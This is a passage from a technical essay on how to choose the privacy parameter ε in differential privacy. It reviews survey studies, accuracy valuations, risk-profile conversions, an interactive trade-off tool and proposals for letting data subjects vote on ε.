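When a custodian holds the true data, as the Census Bureau does, differential privacy normally protects only against the leak through published graphs and charts. Fewer people cared about this leak than about most of the others, and removing the risk had no clear effect on whether those people would share. The estimate is imprecise, so a moderate effect is possible. If every device adds its own noise before sending anything, as in Apple's system, differential privacy protects against all six leaks. For a respondent worried about hackers, where the noise is added matters far more than whether ε is 1 or 5.

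For the second survey, Cummings and colleagues collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, government agencies, news outlets and academic papers, and condensed them into six. None of the six made people more willing to share their data, and some raised false expectations. A description with the phrase "almost no risk" raised the odds that respondents expected protection from hackers by a factor of about 2.6, though differential privacy doesn't provide that protection when a custodian holds the true data.

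Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020) had found the opposite in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users’ Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*. In their four online experiments about a health app, promising differential privacy made people more willing to disclose information, especially sensitive facts. Cummings and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to method. Xiong's team showed the description again to anyone who had misunderstood it and excluded those who still misunderstood. Its results therefore cover people who understood the promise, whereas Cummings and colleagues measured the reaction of people who come across it in the ordinary way.

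Greater willingness to share need not reflect a judgement about the technology, either. Agahari, Dirksen and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Earnest*, asked 1,457 people in the United Kingdom whether they would sell data about their driving. Some read that the marketplace used multi-party computation, a real method for calculating with data without revealing it. Others read that it used "Data Computation Protection", which the researchers had made up. Both descriptions raised trust and willingness to share compared with a marketplace that only asked people to trust it, and their effects did not differ significantly. The study did not cover differential privacy, but the result probably applies there too, because few people can check any such promise.

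Most public descriptions of differential privacy leave out ε. Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, tested explanations that include it, on 963 people. Explanations that state the odds of a harmful inference worked better than both examples of noisy output and standard descriptions. Respondents who were told about ε were also more willing to share their data than those who got a standard description, and their willingness fell as the protection became weaker.

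The diabetes register shows how such an explanation can work. Suppose Jessie has diabetes and her neighbour knows that 522 other residents have it too. The neighbour will conclude that Jessie has diabetes if the published count is above 522.5. At ε = 1, this happens in 30 out of 100 possible publications if her record is left out and in 70 out of 100 if it is included. At ε = 0.1 the figures are 48 and 52, and at ε = 5 they are 4 and 96. Jessie can form an opinion about these numbers without understanding the mathematics behind ε.

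### Is there a preference before the explanation?

People clearly have preferences about hackers, insurers and neighbours, but there is little sign that they have one about ε until someone translates it into a risk of that kind. Many translations are correct. At ε = 1, one could tell Jessie about the cap of 2.7 on the growth of an attacker's odds, the rise in a stranger's belief from 1% to 2.7%, or her neighbour's 30 and 70 in 100. If Weiss and colleagues had told people about the attacker who starts at 50%, they would almost certainly have found much lower thresholds in the large datasets. If the choice of starting card can move the share of shoppers who choose anonymity from 10% to 52%, the choice of translation could plausibly move the ε people accept just as far.

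The answers are still useful. In every study that reports the direction of the effect, people wanted more money or shared less as the protection weakened, so they do respond sensibly to an explanation once they have one. Comparisons made under the same explanation are also more trustworthy than the absolute numbers. An agency could reasonably conclude from this work that people want stronger protection for their messages than for their medical records, or for data that a company keeps for profit, without accepting 2.09 as the right ε for any purpose.

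Cummings and Sarathy identify another gap between the formal guarantee and people's concerns. Some of the people affected say that the guarantee's worst-case attacker does not match the risks they have experienced. They may also worry about what the data reveal about a group, which an ε defined for individuals does not limit. Even with a clear explanation, people could be asked to value something they consider irrelevant.

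### What accuracy is worth

Researchers have studied preferences about privacy much more than needs for accuracy, and Cummings and Sarathy call for better ways to find out how accurate and useful the data have to be. Asking data users is not enough, because those who commented on the Census Bureau's trials could request better figures without giving anything up. The shoppers in Pittsburgh at least had to decide whether anonymity was worth $2 to them.

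Carl Bakker's *Valuing the Census* (2014), a report for Statistics New Zealand, estimated that each dollar spent on the country's census brings about five dollars in net benefits. This is a good argument for holding a census, but it doesn't help to choose ε, because it is an average over all uses of the data and the welfare rule depends on the value of the last small improvement in accuracy. A census could be worth billions even if nobody would notice whether a town's count was wrong by two people or by six.

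In *Effects of Census Accuracy on Apportionment of Congress and Allocations of Federal Funds* (2015), Zachary Seeskin and Bruce Spencer calculated how many House seats and federal dollars would go to the wrong states at several possible levels of error in the state populations. An agency could use the same approach to calculate the effect of changing ε, but it would still have to decide how bad it is for a seat or a dollar to go to the wrong state.

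In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy* (2022), Ryan Steed and colleagues compared the noise from a differentially private method with the ordinary error in official estimates of how many children live in poverty. They simulated the effect of each on grants under Title I, the same school-funding programme that Abowd and Schmutte used. Ordinary error sent about $1 billion of nearly $12 billion to the wrong districts, and adding noise at ε = 0.1 increased this by only about $50 million. The ordinary errors were particularly harmful to disadvantaged groups, and the researchers found that changes to the funding rules could reduce the unequal effects of both kinds of error.

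The noise adds so little partly because it is small compared with the error already in the estimates, as in the survey of smokers. But in a small district where the estimate is typically off by only 10 children, noise of 14 children raises the typical error to about 17. A low total can therefore hide a real loss of accuracy in small districts.

Whether existing errors justify a smaller ε depends on how one measures the harm. If harm is proportional to the dollars misallocated, noise adds less of it where the data are already poor, so the agency can add more noise. Abowd and Schmutte instead use squared errors, and the squares of independent errors add up. The noise then contributes 2/ε² to each count's loss however accurate the original data are, so the best ε stays the same. Steed's results are therefore strong evidence against blaming privacy noise for most of the misallocated money, but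 they lead to a particular ε only once one has decided how harm grows with error.

### Learning a decision-maker's own trade-off

Some researchers do without these prices. They assume that someone has the job of choosing ε and help that person find the balance between privacy and accuracy she likes best. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (Yang, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) does this for a team that wants to release a machine-learning model trained on confidential data. The decision-maker is a developer who understands ε, not one of the people in the data.

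The developer may not know at the start how accurate the model can be at each ε, and she probably couldn't write down a formula for her own priorities. The program has to learn both, which is hard because finding the best accuracy at one ε means training the model many times with different settings, and a busy developer will answer only a few questions about her priorities.

She first sets the range of ε she is willing to consider. The program scores the privacy of each ε in that range from 0 to 1 on a logarithmic scale, and scores accuracy the same way.

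To learn the accuracy curve, the program fixes one value of ε, tries 20 combinations of training settings and keeps the best. This gives one point on the privacy–accuracy frontier. It does not need many points, because Yang and colleagues argue that the frontier has a predictable shape. They derive this for a very simple classifier that answers yes or no depending on the sign of one number. Laplace noise on that number makes the classifier wrong only when it flips the sign, so the accuracy is

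1 − ½ × e^(−Cε),

where C is larger when there are more data or the pattern in them is stronger. With no useful information the accuracy is 50%, as for a coin toss, and it approaches 100% as ε grows. Against the logarithm of ε, this is an S-shaped curve. (Against ε itself it has no S, only a steep rise that levels off.) For other models the researchers assume a similar S with four adjustable numbers, which set its height, its lowest point, its steepness and its midpoint. After each round of training, the program updates its estimate of these numbers and of how uncertain they are.

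To estimate the developer's priorities, the program models her as giving privacy a weight w and accuracy a weight 1 − w. Her satisfaction is the smaller of the two scores after each is divided by its weight. The table applies this to the simple classifier with C = 10 and ε ranging from 0.01 to 1. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| ε | Accuracy | Privacy score | Accuracy score | Satisfaction if w = 0.5 | Satisfaction if w = 0.25 |
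|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.8% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.03 | 63.0% | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 81.6% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 97.5% | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 1.05 |
| 1 | Almost 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A developer who weights privacy and accuracy equally does best near ε = 0.1, and one who puts three quarters of the weight on accuracy does best near 0.3. The rule counts only the smaller of the two results, so extra accuracy cannot make up for poor privacy. The researchers chose it over a weighted sum because, on the S-shaped curves they examined, the optimum under a weighted sum was nearly always at one end of the range, so a weighted sum could not represent someone who wants a compromise.

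The usual way to learn such weights is to ask someone which of two options is better, but each answer gives little information. Here the program draws a whole trade-off curve, which may be hypothetical, and the developer marks the point she likes best. The program models her as sometimes making mistakes but being more likely to mark points that satisfy her more. In the example, a developer with equal weights would be about 11 times as likely to mark ε = 0.1 as ε = 0.3. If she marks 0.3, the program lowers its estimate of the weight she puts on privacy.

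The program also selects the next curve to ask about and the next ε to use for training, each time taking the option predicted to improve the final choice most. In the tests, it alternated between one round of training and one question, for 20 steps in total. At the end, it recommends the ε with the highest expected satisfaction.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, with 30 runs each. Two were standard tables of personal data, Adult and Dutch, on which they trained a simple classifier with ε between 0.01 and 0.5. The other four were image collections, on which they adapted a larger model already trained on other images, with ε up to 16 or 64. They compared the method with six existing ones, most of which ask people to compare a few options at a time. Theirs estimated the weights more accurately and came closer to the best trade-off on all six datasets, although on Dutch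 neither of the two versions of the S-shaped curve was consistently better than the other. In a separate test on preferences alone, the program learned more from well-chosen curves than from well-chosen pairs.

The researchers tested the program only on simulated developers. They drew each developer's weights at random and generated her answers from the same satisfaction formula and model of mistakes that the program uses. The results changed little when the program's estimate of how often people make mistakes was slightly wrong. But the tests show only that the program can recover preferences that are stable and of the assumed form, and the gift-card experiment gives reason to doubt that people have such preferences. Random mistakes average out over several questions, but if the first curve a developer sees changes what she considers a reasonable ε, the program will record that influence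 as her preference.

A trial with real developers could check this fairly easily by showing the same developer different opening curves on different days and seeing whether she ends up with the same ε. The trial could also label the privacy axis with odds like Jessie's, because a bare ε is abstract to developers, while the percentages used for accuracy are familiar. Expertise alone does not seem to give people an intuition for ε, since the experts in Dibia and colleagues' interviews disagreed widely.

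The range that the developer sets at the start also matters, because the program can never recommend an ε outside it. In the example, the exact limits make little difference. Raising the top from 1 to 10 moves the best ε for equal weights only from about 0.09 to 0.11. But Yang and colleagues leave the limits to the context. They suggest a ceiling of about 1 for patient records and accept that a company improving its keyboard might go as high as 16. A developer who follows this advice makes most of the decision by choosing the range, before answering any questions.

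The search itself also reduces privacy. The program trains the model hundreds of times on the confidential data, but the researchers count only the ε of the final version, reasoning that outsiders never see the others. Yet the choice of ε and of the training settings depends on those earlier runs, so it can reveal a little about the people in the data. The Census Bureau avoided this by tuning its system on the 2010 records, and a company with a similar dataset that is older or public could do the same.

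## Can a limit on risk or on error fix the privacy level?

Few people can say whether ε should be 1 or 2, but many could set a limit on risk or on error. They might say that a neighbour should never become more than 30% sure that Jessie has diabetes, or that a published count should usually be within 20 people of the truth. A formula can convert the limit on risk to a maximum ε and the limit on error to a minimum.

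### Hiding one student among four

*How Much Is Enough?* (Lee and Clifton, 2011) gives an early method of this kind. In its example, one of four students in a course, Terry, has been on academic probation. The school wants to publish a noisy average for the other three without revealing who is missing. An attacker knows each student's school year and days of absence (1, 2, 3 and, for Terry, 10). Before the average is published, the attacker has a 1 in 4 chance of guessing who is missing. Lee and Clifton want to keep that chance at or below 1 in 3 after publication.

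The attacker calculates the mean days absent for each of the four possible groups and compares it with the published figure. The mean is 2 days for the group without Terry and 4.3 to 5 days for the others, so a low published figure suggests that Terry is missing from the group. At ε = 2, a published mean of 2.2 days would make the attacker 62% sure of this. If the school published the mean school year instead, a figure of 2.2 at the same ε would make the attacker only 34% sure.

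For n people, Lee and Clifton's upper bound on the attacker's chance is the formula behind the risks in Weiss and colleagues' survey, with ε multiplied by g/s:

1/(1 + (n − 1) × e^(−ε × g/s)),

where s is the sensitivity of the statistic and g is the largest gap between the answers for the possible groups. Keeping this at or below 1/3 limits ε to 0.34 for the mean school year, 0.38 for mean absences and 1.62 for median absences. The median allows a larger ε because the four possible medians are 2, 2, 3 and 3, which lie close together compared with a sensitivity of 4. A calculation that uses the exact gaps raises its limit to 2.77.

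The right ε therefore depends on the statistic and on everyone's actual data, including data on people outside the published group. Lee and Clifton imagine Purdue University publishing the average distance travelled by the alumni on a confidential list of possible speakers. Purdue's Apollo astronauts have been nearly 400,000 km from campus, and outliers like them change the appropriate ε as well as the noise.

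The risk limit also doesn't depend on whether the result is useful. At ε = 0.38, the noise on mean absences has a standard deviation of more than 10 days, but the true mean is 2 days.

### From a limit on belief to ε

A simpler conversion needs no confidential values. Suppose an attacker believes with probability p that Jessie is on the diabetes register, and the custodian wants to ensure that publication raises this belief at most r-fold, to rp. The attacker's odds start at p/(1 − p), and differential privacy lets them grow by a factor of at most e^ε. The custodian sets the highest possible odds equal to the odds for a belief of rp:

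e^ε × p/(1 − p) = rp/(1 − rp).

Solving for ε gives

ε = ln[r(1 − p)/(1 − rp)].

With r = 3 and p = 10%, the belief may rise to 30%. The odds then rise from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of 3.86, so ε is about 1.35.

This is the simplest case of a formula in Kazan and Reiter's *Prior-itizing Privacy* (2023). It applies when the secret is whether someone is in the dataset. If the attacker already knows that Jessie took part in a survey and wants to learn her answer, the permitted ε can be half as large. This is because Kazan and Reiter define neighbouring datasets by the presence or absence of one person, so changing an answer counts as two changes (removing her record and adding a different one).

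The rule that no attacker may triple a belief can therefore lead to very different privacy levels:

| Attacker the custodian has in mind, with r = 3 | Largest ε |
|---|---|
| Anyone, including people who know that Jessie took part | 0.55 |
| Wants to know whether she is in the data, belief near zero | 1.10 |
| The same, belief of 10% | 1.35 |
| The same, belief of 20% | 1.79 |
| The same, belief of 30% | 3.04 |
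| The same, belief above 33.3% | No limit |

The last row has no limit because three times 33.3% is already certainty. Kazan and Reiter warn that an agency with a flat rule like this implicitly accepts any ε for such attackers.

### When people's data are related

The conversion assumes that the attacker's beliefs about everyone else's data don't depend on whether Jessie is in the dataset or on what her record contains.

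An infection that spreads within households breaks this assumption. Suppose a register counts the cases in a town, and the five people in Jessie's household either all have the infection or all don't. An attacker who knows about everyone else in town gives the household a 10% chance of being infected. The custodian has chosen ε = 1.35 to keep the attacker's belief below 30%. But the two possible counts differ by five, so the odds can grow by a factor of e^(5 × 1.35), or about 850, and the belief can reach 99%.

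Differential privacy still holds in this example, because the other four records would raise the attacker's belief to 96% even without Jessie's. But the custodian's promise of 30% fails. Kazan and Reiter acknowledge that without independence, the increase in belief can be arbitrarily large.

Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, describe three ways to separate what a person's record reveals from what the data reveal about people in general. One can assume that people's records are independent, assume that the attacker already knows every other record, or compare the attacker's conclusions with and without the person's record. They think none is best for every purpose, and choose the second because it makes the guarantee easiest to explain.

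That attacker is the worst case for what one record adds, but someone who knows less could learn more from the publication. Anyone who knew that the other four members of the household were infected would already know about Jessie and could learn very little from the published count.

### Risk profiles

Tripling a belief about someone can ruin them if it rises from 30% to 90%, but a belief that rises from one in a million to three in a million is still negligible. Kazan and Reiter therefore have the agency draw up a risk profile, a curve showing the largest acceptable increase for each starting belief. The agency works out the ε that each point on the curve allows and uses the smallest. These calculations use no confidential data, so they don't use up any of the privacy budget.

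In one of their examples, a healthcare provider wants to publish how many people in various demographic groups have a particular cancer. It will accept an r-fold increase in belief or a final belief of 25%, whichever is more permissive. This curve is strictest where the two limits meet, at a starting belief of 25% divided by r, and there the formula becomes ε = ln[(r − 0.25)/0.75].

| Largest increase, r | ε with a flat limit | ε with the risk profile | Standard deviation of the noise with the profile | Chance of publishing the exact count |
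|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2.74 people | 25% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 1.30 | 1.02 people | 57% |
| 6 | 0.90 | 2.04 | 0.59 people | 77% |

Most of the increase in ε comes from considering fewer attackers, though Kazan and Reiter present it as a benefit of tailoring the limit to what the agency cares about. The flat limit covers attackers who want to learn a participant's answers, while the profile covers only those who want to learn whether someone is in the data. With r = 3, that restriction alone raises ε from 0.55 to 1.10, and the 25% allowance raises it to 1.30.

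In another example, an agency surveys 5% of a region about the same cancer, and the attacker doesn't know who took part, which also protects people. With r = 3 and a final belief of up to 2.5%, the agency can use an ε of 1.09. If it surveyed only 1 person in 2,000, it could use an ε of 3.94. But people talk about the surveys they have answered. At ε = 3.94, a colleague who knows that a woman took part, and thinks there is a 1% chance she has the cancer, could become 96% sure that she does.

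De Fondeville advises against limiting the range of starting beliefs, because the information available to attackers may change over time. For published statistics this seems safer, since an agency cannot withdraw a table when somebody later obtains the list of participants. It also requires more noise, as the difference between ε = 0.55 and ε = 3.94 shows.

### Repeated releases

Kazan and Reiter's method covers only pure ε-differential privacy, so an agency that publishes every month has to divide its ε by the number of releases. Kazan and colleagues extend the method to guarantees with a δ, which allow finer accounting of the privacy loss across releases. The agency then promises that the limit on an attacker's belief will hold with, say, 99% probability. As long as δ is far smaller than the 1% chance of failure, the limit is almost the same as under pure differential privacy.

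Their example is a government agency that publishes monthly statistics on the use of a secure database. Only a few people have access, and their names are secret. Over a year, the agency wants no attacker's belief that a given person has access to rise by more than 20 percentage points. The largest possible rise is

(e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1),

which is 20 points at a total ε of 0.81. The worst case is an attacker who starts at 40% and ends at 60%.

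Simple addition allows an ε of 0.068 in each of the 12 months. The newer method allows 0.135, which halves the noise on every monthly count. Kazan and colleagues call this "not an apples-to-apples comparison". The two methods make different assumptions about the attacker, and part of the newer one's apparent gain comes from accepting a 1% chance that the limit on belief will fail.

The same calculations can show how quickly small daily losses add up. Kazan and colleagues consider a company that publishes statistics about its subscribers every day, each time with a small privacy loss (ρ = 0.01, in the measure the Census Bureau also used). An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a given person subscribes could be at most 83% sure after a week and at most 96% sure after a month.

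### Comparing the odds with and without a person's record

Pathiraja and Reiter set the limit on a different quantity. They compare the attacker's odds that a person has a condition if she is in the study with the odds if she is not. The ratio of the two may differ from 1 before the agency publishes anything, because participants may be more likely to have the condition. The agency decides how much publication may multiply this ratio, and can allow a different multiple, B, for each starting ratio. Then

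ε = ½ × ln B.

Their example uses the size of a real study of Crohn's disease, a bowel condition. The study had 1,095 participants, about half of whom had the disease, compared with about 1 in 800 people in the population. In their version, the agency chooses the last participant's group at random, so that even someone who knows everyone else's disease status can't deduce hers.

An attacker who knows how rare the disease is starts with a ratio of about 800. The agency in the example lets publication multiply this ratio by up to five, so ε can be at most 0.805. An attacker who knows nothing about the disease gives everyone a 50% chance of having it, and so starts with a ratio of 1. The agency lets publication only double this ratio, so ε can be at most 0.347. The agency uses 0.347 to be safe against both attackers.

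The worse-informed attacker therefore determines ε, and an agency that thought nobody so poorly informed would attack could more than double it. The rest of the risk profile has no effect. Even if the agency had allowed hundredfold increases for every other starting ratio, ε would still be 0.347, because it is half the natural logarithm of 2, the maximum factor of increase the agency chose for this attacker's starting ratio.

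Learning that a person took part in the study also reveals far more about her than the statistics do. It raises the estimated chance that she has Crohn's disease from 1 in 800 to 1 in 2, and no choice of ε can prevent that.

This conversion also needs the independence assumption, which Pathiraja and Reiter consider doubtful for small datasets if the attacker may know the total number of cases. They also prove, without that assumption, that the probability an attacker gives to a fact about someone can be at most e^(2ε) times what it would be without her record. But this limit is the same for all attackers, so an agency can't combine it with a risk profile.

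### Showing the risk to people in the data

The methods so far consider everyone who could be in a dataset. *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (Zhu and Castro Fernandez, 2023) proposes giving the custodian a score for each person in the actual dataset, which shows how exposed they are relative to each other. For Laplace noise, a person's score is how much the statistic changes when her record is removed, plus a term that grows with the noise. If one of three patients has a disease and the hospital publishes the number of cases, then at ε = 1 that patient scores 2 and the others score 1. At ε = 0.1, which adds more noise, the scores are 11 and 10, so the patient with the disease hardly stands out.

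Zhu and Castro Fernandez tested whether these scores help people choose. They recruited 100 people online with a background in computing or mathematics, and kept the 56 who passed a quiz on differential privacy. The participants chose an ε between 0.5 and 5 for each of two statistics, and were told to protect the people in the data while keeping the answers as accurate as possible. All 56 saw how much the published figure could vary at each ε, and 27 also saw the range of scores.

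For both statistics, 19 of those 27 chose either 1.5 or 2. The choices of the other 29 were much more scattered, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. The scores influenced people's choices, but the consistency of those choices doesn't show that they were good. When another 20 participants saw the scores as histograms, eight chose 3.5 or more for one of the statistics. The researchers suggest that the histograms may have drawn attention to the well-protected majority and away from the few people at high risk.

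The custodian can also set a threshold, such as requiring the lowest score to be at least 90% of the highest, and let an algorithm choose ε. Zhu and Castro Fernandez consider this more intuitive than choosing ε directly. For a simple count, though, the lowest score is always 1/(1 + ε) of the highest, as long as the data include both people with the condition and people without it. A 90% threshold is then equivalent to ε = 0.11.

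For other statistics, the threshold depends on the data, so the chosen ε may itself reveal something about the people in the dataset, and the custodian can't simply publish it. Zhu and Castro Fernandez offer a second algorithm that makes ε safe to publish, but it uses some of the privacy budget and matches the threshold less exactly. Kazan and Reiter's method lets the agency publish both its risk profile and its ε without this problem.

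### Starting from the error

The same kind of conversion works from the other side. Naldi and D'Acquisto (2015), in *Differential Privacy: An Estimation Theory-Based Method for Choosing Epsilon*, start from a margin of error and a level of confidence. With Laplace noise on a count, the chance of an error larger than t people is e^(−εt). If the custodian will accept a larger error with probability s, then

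ε = ln(1/s)/t.

If a count of 100 must be within 20% of the truth four times out of five, then the largest allowed error, t, is 20 and the allowed probability of exceeding it, s, is 0.2, so ε is 0.08.

A margin set as a percentage gives the weakest privacy protection to people in the smallest places, where neighbours probably know most about each other. The same rule gives an ε of about 0.015 in Jessie's town, which has 523 cases, and an ε of 2 in a hamlet with four cases, where the margin is less than one person.

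The formula also uses the true count, which is confidential. If the custodian announced the rule and the resulting ε of 0.08, anyone could calculate that the count is about 100. Setting the margin as a number of people avoids this, because a margin of 20 people either way gives the same ε for every count. De Fondeville recommends planning the analysis as though nobody had collected the data yet, using public figures and cautious assumptions instead of the real values. If the size of the dataset is confidential, the custodian can use a little of the privacy budget to estimate it.

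De Fondeville also starts from the conclusion an analyst wants to draw, which is often more relevant than the error in a single number. His example tests whether a group's average is above a certain value. He asks how much noise the custodian can add if the chance of missing a real difference may rise by no more than 1%. He uses Gaussian noise with a parameter μ and, as with ε, a smaller μ means more noise. The last column of the table follows from his formula for membership attacks.

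| People in the dataset | Smallest μ that keeps the test reliable | True members an attacker could detect with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.9 | Almost all |
| 100 | 0.28 | 9% |
| 500 | 0.048 | 5.5% |

An attacker who guessed at random would detect 5%. With 500 people, the analyst can therefore have a reliable test while the attacker learns almost nothing, because one person has little effect on an average of 500 and hiding her takes little noise. With 15 people, a reliable test leaves them practically no protection.

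### When no ε satisfies both limits

If the maximum ε from the risk limit is below the minimum from the error limit, no value satisfies both. Kazan and Reiter come close to this situation in an example with public data from Durham County, North Carolina. An agency wants to publish the number of infant deaths in 2020, when the county had 4,012 live births. A national target allowed at most 6 infant deaths per 1,000 live births. The agency wants the noise to have less than a 10% chance of changing whether the county appears to meet the target.

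The county would meet the target with 24 deaths or fewer. If the true count is 24 or 25, an error of even one death in the wrong direction changes the answer. The chance of such an error is 1/(e^ε + 1), so ε has to be about 2.2 to reduce it to 10%. Kazan and Reiter calculate the ε allowed under several risk profiles. The last column of the table below follows from the formula.

| Largest increase in belief, or final belief if more permissive | Largest ε | Chance of a wrong answer on the target |
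|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold, or 10% | 0.20 | 45% |
| 2-fold, or 25% | 0.85 | 30% |
| 5-fold, or 25% | 1.85 | 14% |
| 5-fold, or 50% | 2.20 | 10% |

Only the loosest profile is compatible with the error limit, and just barely. Under that profile, an attacker who starts out 50% sure can become 90% sure. An agency that insisted on the second row would have no acceptable ε. The example proved realistic, because the county's actual rate was 6.2, which corresponds to 25 deaths.

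The agency can sometimes avoid the clash by publishing a different figure, such as a five-year rate. Over five years the county would have about 20,000 births, so a rate that missed the target by a quarter of a point would be five deaths away from it. At ε = 0.85, the chance of a wrong answer would fall from 30% to about 1%. But the figure would describe five years instead of one, and the problem would return if the five-year count were very close to the target.

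Otherwise the agency has to relax one of the limits, and de Fondeville describes two approaches. With a privacy-first approach, the agency fixes the acceptable risk and then checks whether the results are accurate enough. If they aren't, it questions whether to publish at all. With a utility-first approach, it fixes the accuracy it needs and finds the smallest risk that allows it. If it then publishes, it is accepting that the benefits outweigh that risk.

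### Where the value judgement goes

None of these methods removes the value judgement. Kazan and Reiter acknowledge that an agency replaces the choice of ε with the choice of a risk profile. De Fondeville calls the acceptable level of risk a socio-political decision. The case for doing so is that a risk profile is easier to discuss than ε. A patients' group may have no opinion on ε = 1.35, but it can object to letting an insurer's suspicion rise from 10% to 30%. An agency that writes down its limits can also apply them to the next dataset, and critics can check whether it did.

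A limit on risk still leaves the agency a lot of freedom. A limit such as "no more than triple" allowed anything from ε = 0.55 to no limit on ε at all, depending on which attacker the agency had in mind. The choice of attacker is also harder for outsiders to notice than the choice of r. Kazan and colleagues give the example of a technology company that reports ε = 1.8 and whose services 10% of people use. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that someone is a user can become 86% sure, a 1.7-fold increase. One who starts at 10% can reach 40%, a fourfold increase. The company could truthfully advertise either the 1.7-fold increase or the final belief of 40%.

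A limit on what an attacker can believe also may not prevent harm. If an insurer raises premiums for anyone it thinks is at least 20% likely to be ill, a cap of 30% still allows its estimate for a patient to rise from 10% to above that threshold. *Persuasive Privacy* (Bon, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) includes harm in the definition of privacy. The custodian specifies which decisions an attacker might make and how bad each would be, then limits how much publication may help the attacker make the harmful ones. Pure differential privacy is a special case. This brings the limit closer to what people fear, but the custodian now has to choose the decisions, their weights and the largest acceptable loss.

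The order in which an agency considers risk and accuracy may matter more than any of these numbers. Kazan and Reiter suggest that an agency compare the accuracy under several risk profiles and try others if none gives a satisfactory balance. In the Durham example, the error limit effectively determines the profile, and the risk limit only describes the risk the agency has accepted. The Census Bureau's accuracy target for redistricting had a similar effect. A risk limit can restrain an agency only if the agency sets it before seeing how much accuracy would be lost, and is prepared to leave some figures unpublished.

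## Could the people in the data vote on it?

When an agency sets a limit on risk, the agency is still making the decision. Kohli and Laskowski (2018), in *Epsilon Voting*, propose letting the people whose data are at risk decide instead. Each person reports the ε they want, and a rule combines the reports into one value.

They ask whether such a rule can be truthful, private, anonymous and responsive. A rule is truthful if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want. Otherwise people have a reason to exaggerate, and Krehbiel expects both data subjects and analysts to do so whenever they lose nothing by it. A rule is private if the chosen ε reveals little about any one person's report, which may be as sensitive as the prices in Ghosh and Roth's auction. It is anonymous if it makes no difference who sent which report. Responsiveness is needed because a rule that sets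 ε = 1 whatever people say would satisfy the other three requirements perfectly.

### The median and the mean

Suppose five people want ε to be 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 10. The mean is 3.5 and the median is 2.

If the mean is used, people can gain by exaggerating. The person who wants 4 can get exactly 4 by reporting 6.5, and the person who wants 10 can get exactly 10 by reporting 42.5. With the median, neither of them gains anything. The person who wants 10 could report a million and the median would still be 2. She can move it only by reporting less than 2, which would lower it. Likewise, the people who want less than 2 can move the median only by reporting more than 2, which would raise it. In a head-to-head majority vote, 2 would also beat any other value. Against 4, for example, it would win by three votes to two.

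If people have no feeling for ε, the ballot could instead ask how sure a neighbour should be able to become that Jessie has diabetes, starting from 50%. The five values of ε correspond to 62%, 73%, 88%, 98% and over 99.99%. The median answer is 88%, which is ε = 2 again. The mean answer is 84%, which corresponds to ε = 1.7, so the mean depends on how the ballot words the question. This is another advantage of the median, but it assumes that people want the same thing under both wordings, which the survey evidence gives reason to doubt.

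A vote collects only each person's favourite ε, so the median ignores how strongly people feel. Abowd and Schmutte's welfare rule, which adds up everyone's gains and losses, can give very different answers for the same five people, even if their favourites don't change. If they all mind privacy loss equally, the person who wants 10 must value accuracy a thousand times as much as the person who wants 1, and the best ε is about 6. If they all value accuracy equally, the person who wants 0.5 must mind privacy loss 8,000 times as much as the person who wants 10, and the best ε is about 0.8.

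### When do preferences have a single peak?

The argument for the median assumes that each person has one favourite ε and likes other values less the further they are from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

The assumption holds in Abowd and Schmutte's model. With Laplace noise, a person's utility there is, apart from a constant,

−kε − c/ε²,

where k is how much she minds privacy loss and c is how much she minds noise. The slope of this curve is 2c/ε³ − k. If k and c are both positive, the slope is positive when ε is small, falls steadily as ε grows and reaches zero once, at

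ε = (2c/k)^(1/3).

Utility therefore rises up to that value and falls after it. The same is true if the harm from lost privacy grows with e^ε − 1 instead of ε. Someone who cares only about accuracy wants the highest ε on offer, and someone who cares only about privacy wants the lowest. These preferences are also single-peaked.

But privacy loss may level off, because someone whose secret is fully exposed has no more privacy to lose. Suppose Jessie counts a loss of $1 for each percentage point by which her neighbour's belief can rise above 50%, and $15 for each person in the standard deviation of the published count's noise. She loses about $44 at ε = 1, $54 at ε = 5 and $52 at ε = 10. Her favourite ε is close to 1, but she prefers 10 to 5, because her secret is already almost completely exposed at 5, and moving to 10 exposes little more while improving the statistics.

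With preferences like these, honest voting is no longer always a voter's best choice under the median rule. Suppose the other four votes are 0.5, 5, 10 and 20. If Jessie votes honestly for 1, the median is 5, which is the worst of the three for her. If she votes for 10 instead, the median is 10, which she prefers.

A person's preferences can also have two peaks when a figure is useful to them only above some level of accuracy. In the Durham County example, an ε of about 2.2 was needed to judge reliably whether the county had met its target for infant deaths. A resident who wants the figure only for that purpose might like 2.2 best but prefer 0.1 to 1, because the figure would be useless to her at either of the lower values and 0.1 protects her privacy better.

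Whether a vote on ε can be truthful therefore depends on facts about people's preferences that nobody seems to have measured. Surveys of acceptable ε measured the single point at which people refuse to share, which cannot show whether someone's preferences have a second peak.

### What is left if people may want anything

Kohli and Laskowski find that if the rule has to work for every possible set of preferences, the only feasible rules are what they call "randomized dictatorships with phantoms". Under these rules, at most one person's report affects the chosen ε.

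This result resembles two theorems by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard 1973) shows that every voting system that doesn't use chance gives somebody, in some situation, a reason to vote dishonestly, unless one person always gets her way or there are at most two possible outcomes. The theorem doesn't apply to the median rule because that rule has to be truthful only for single-peaked preferences.

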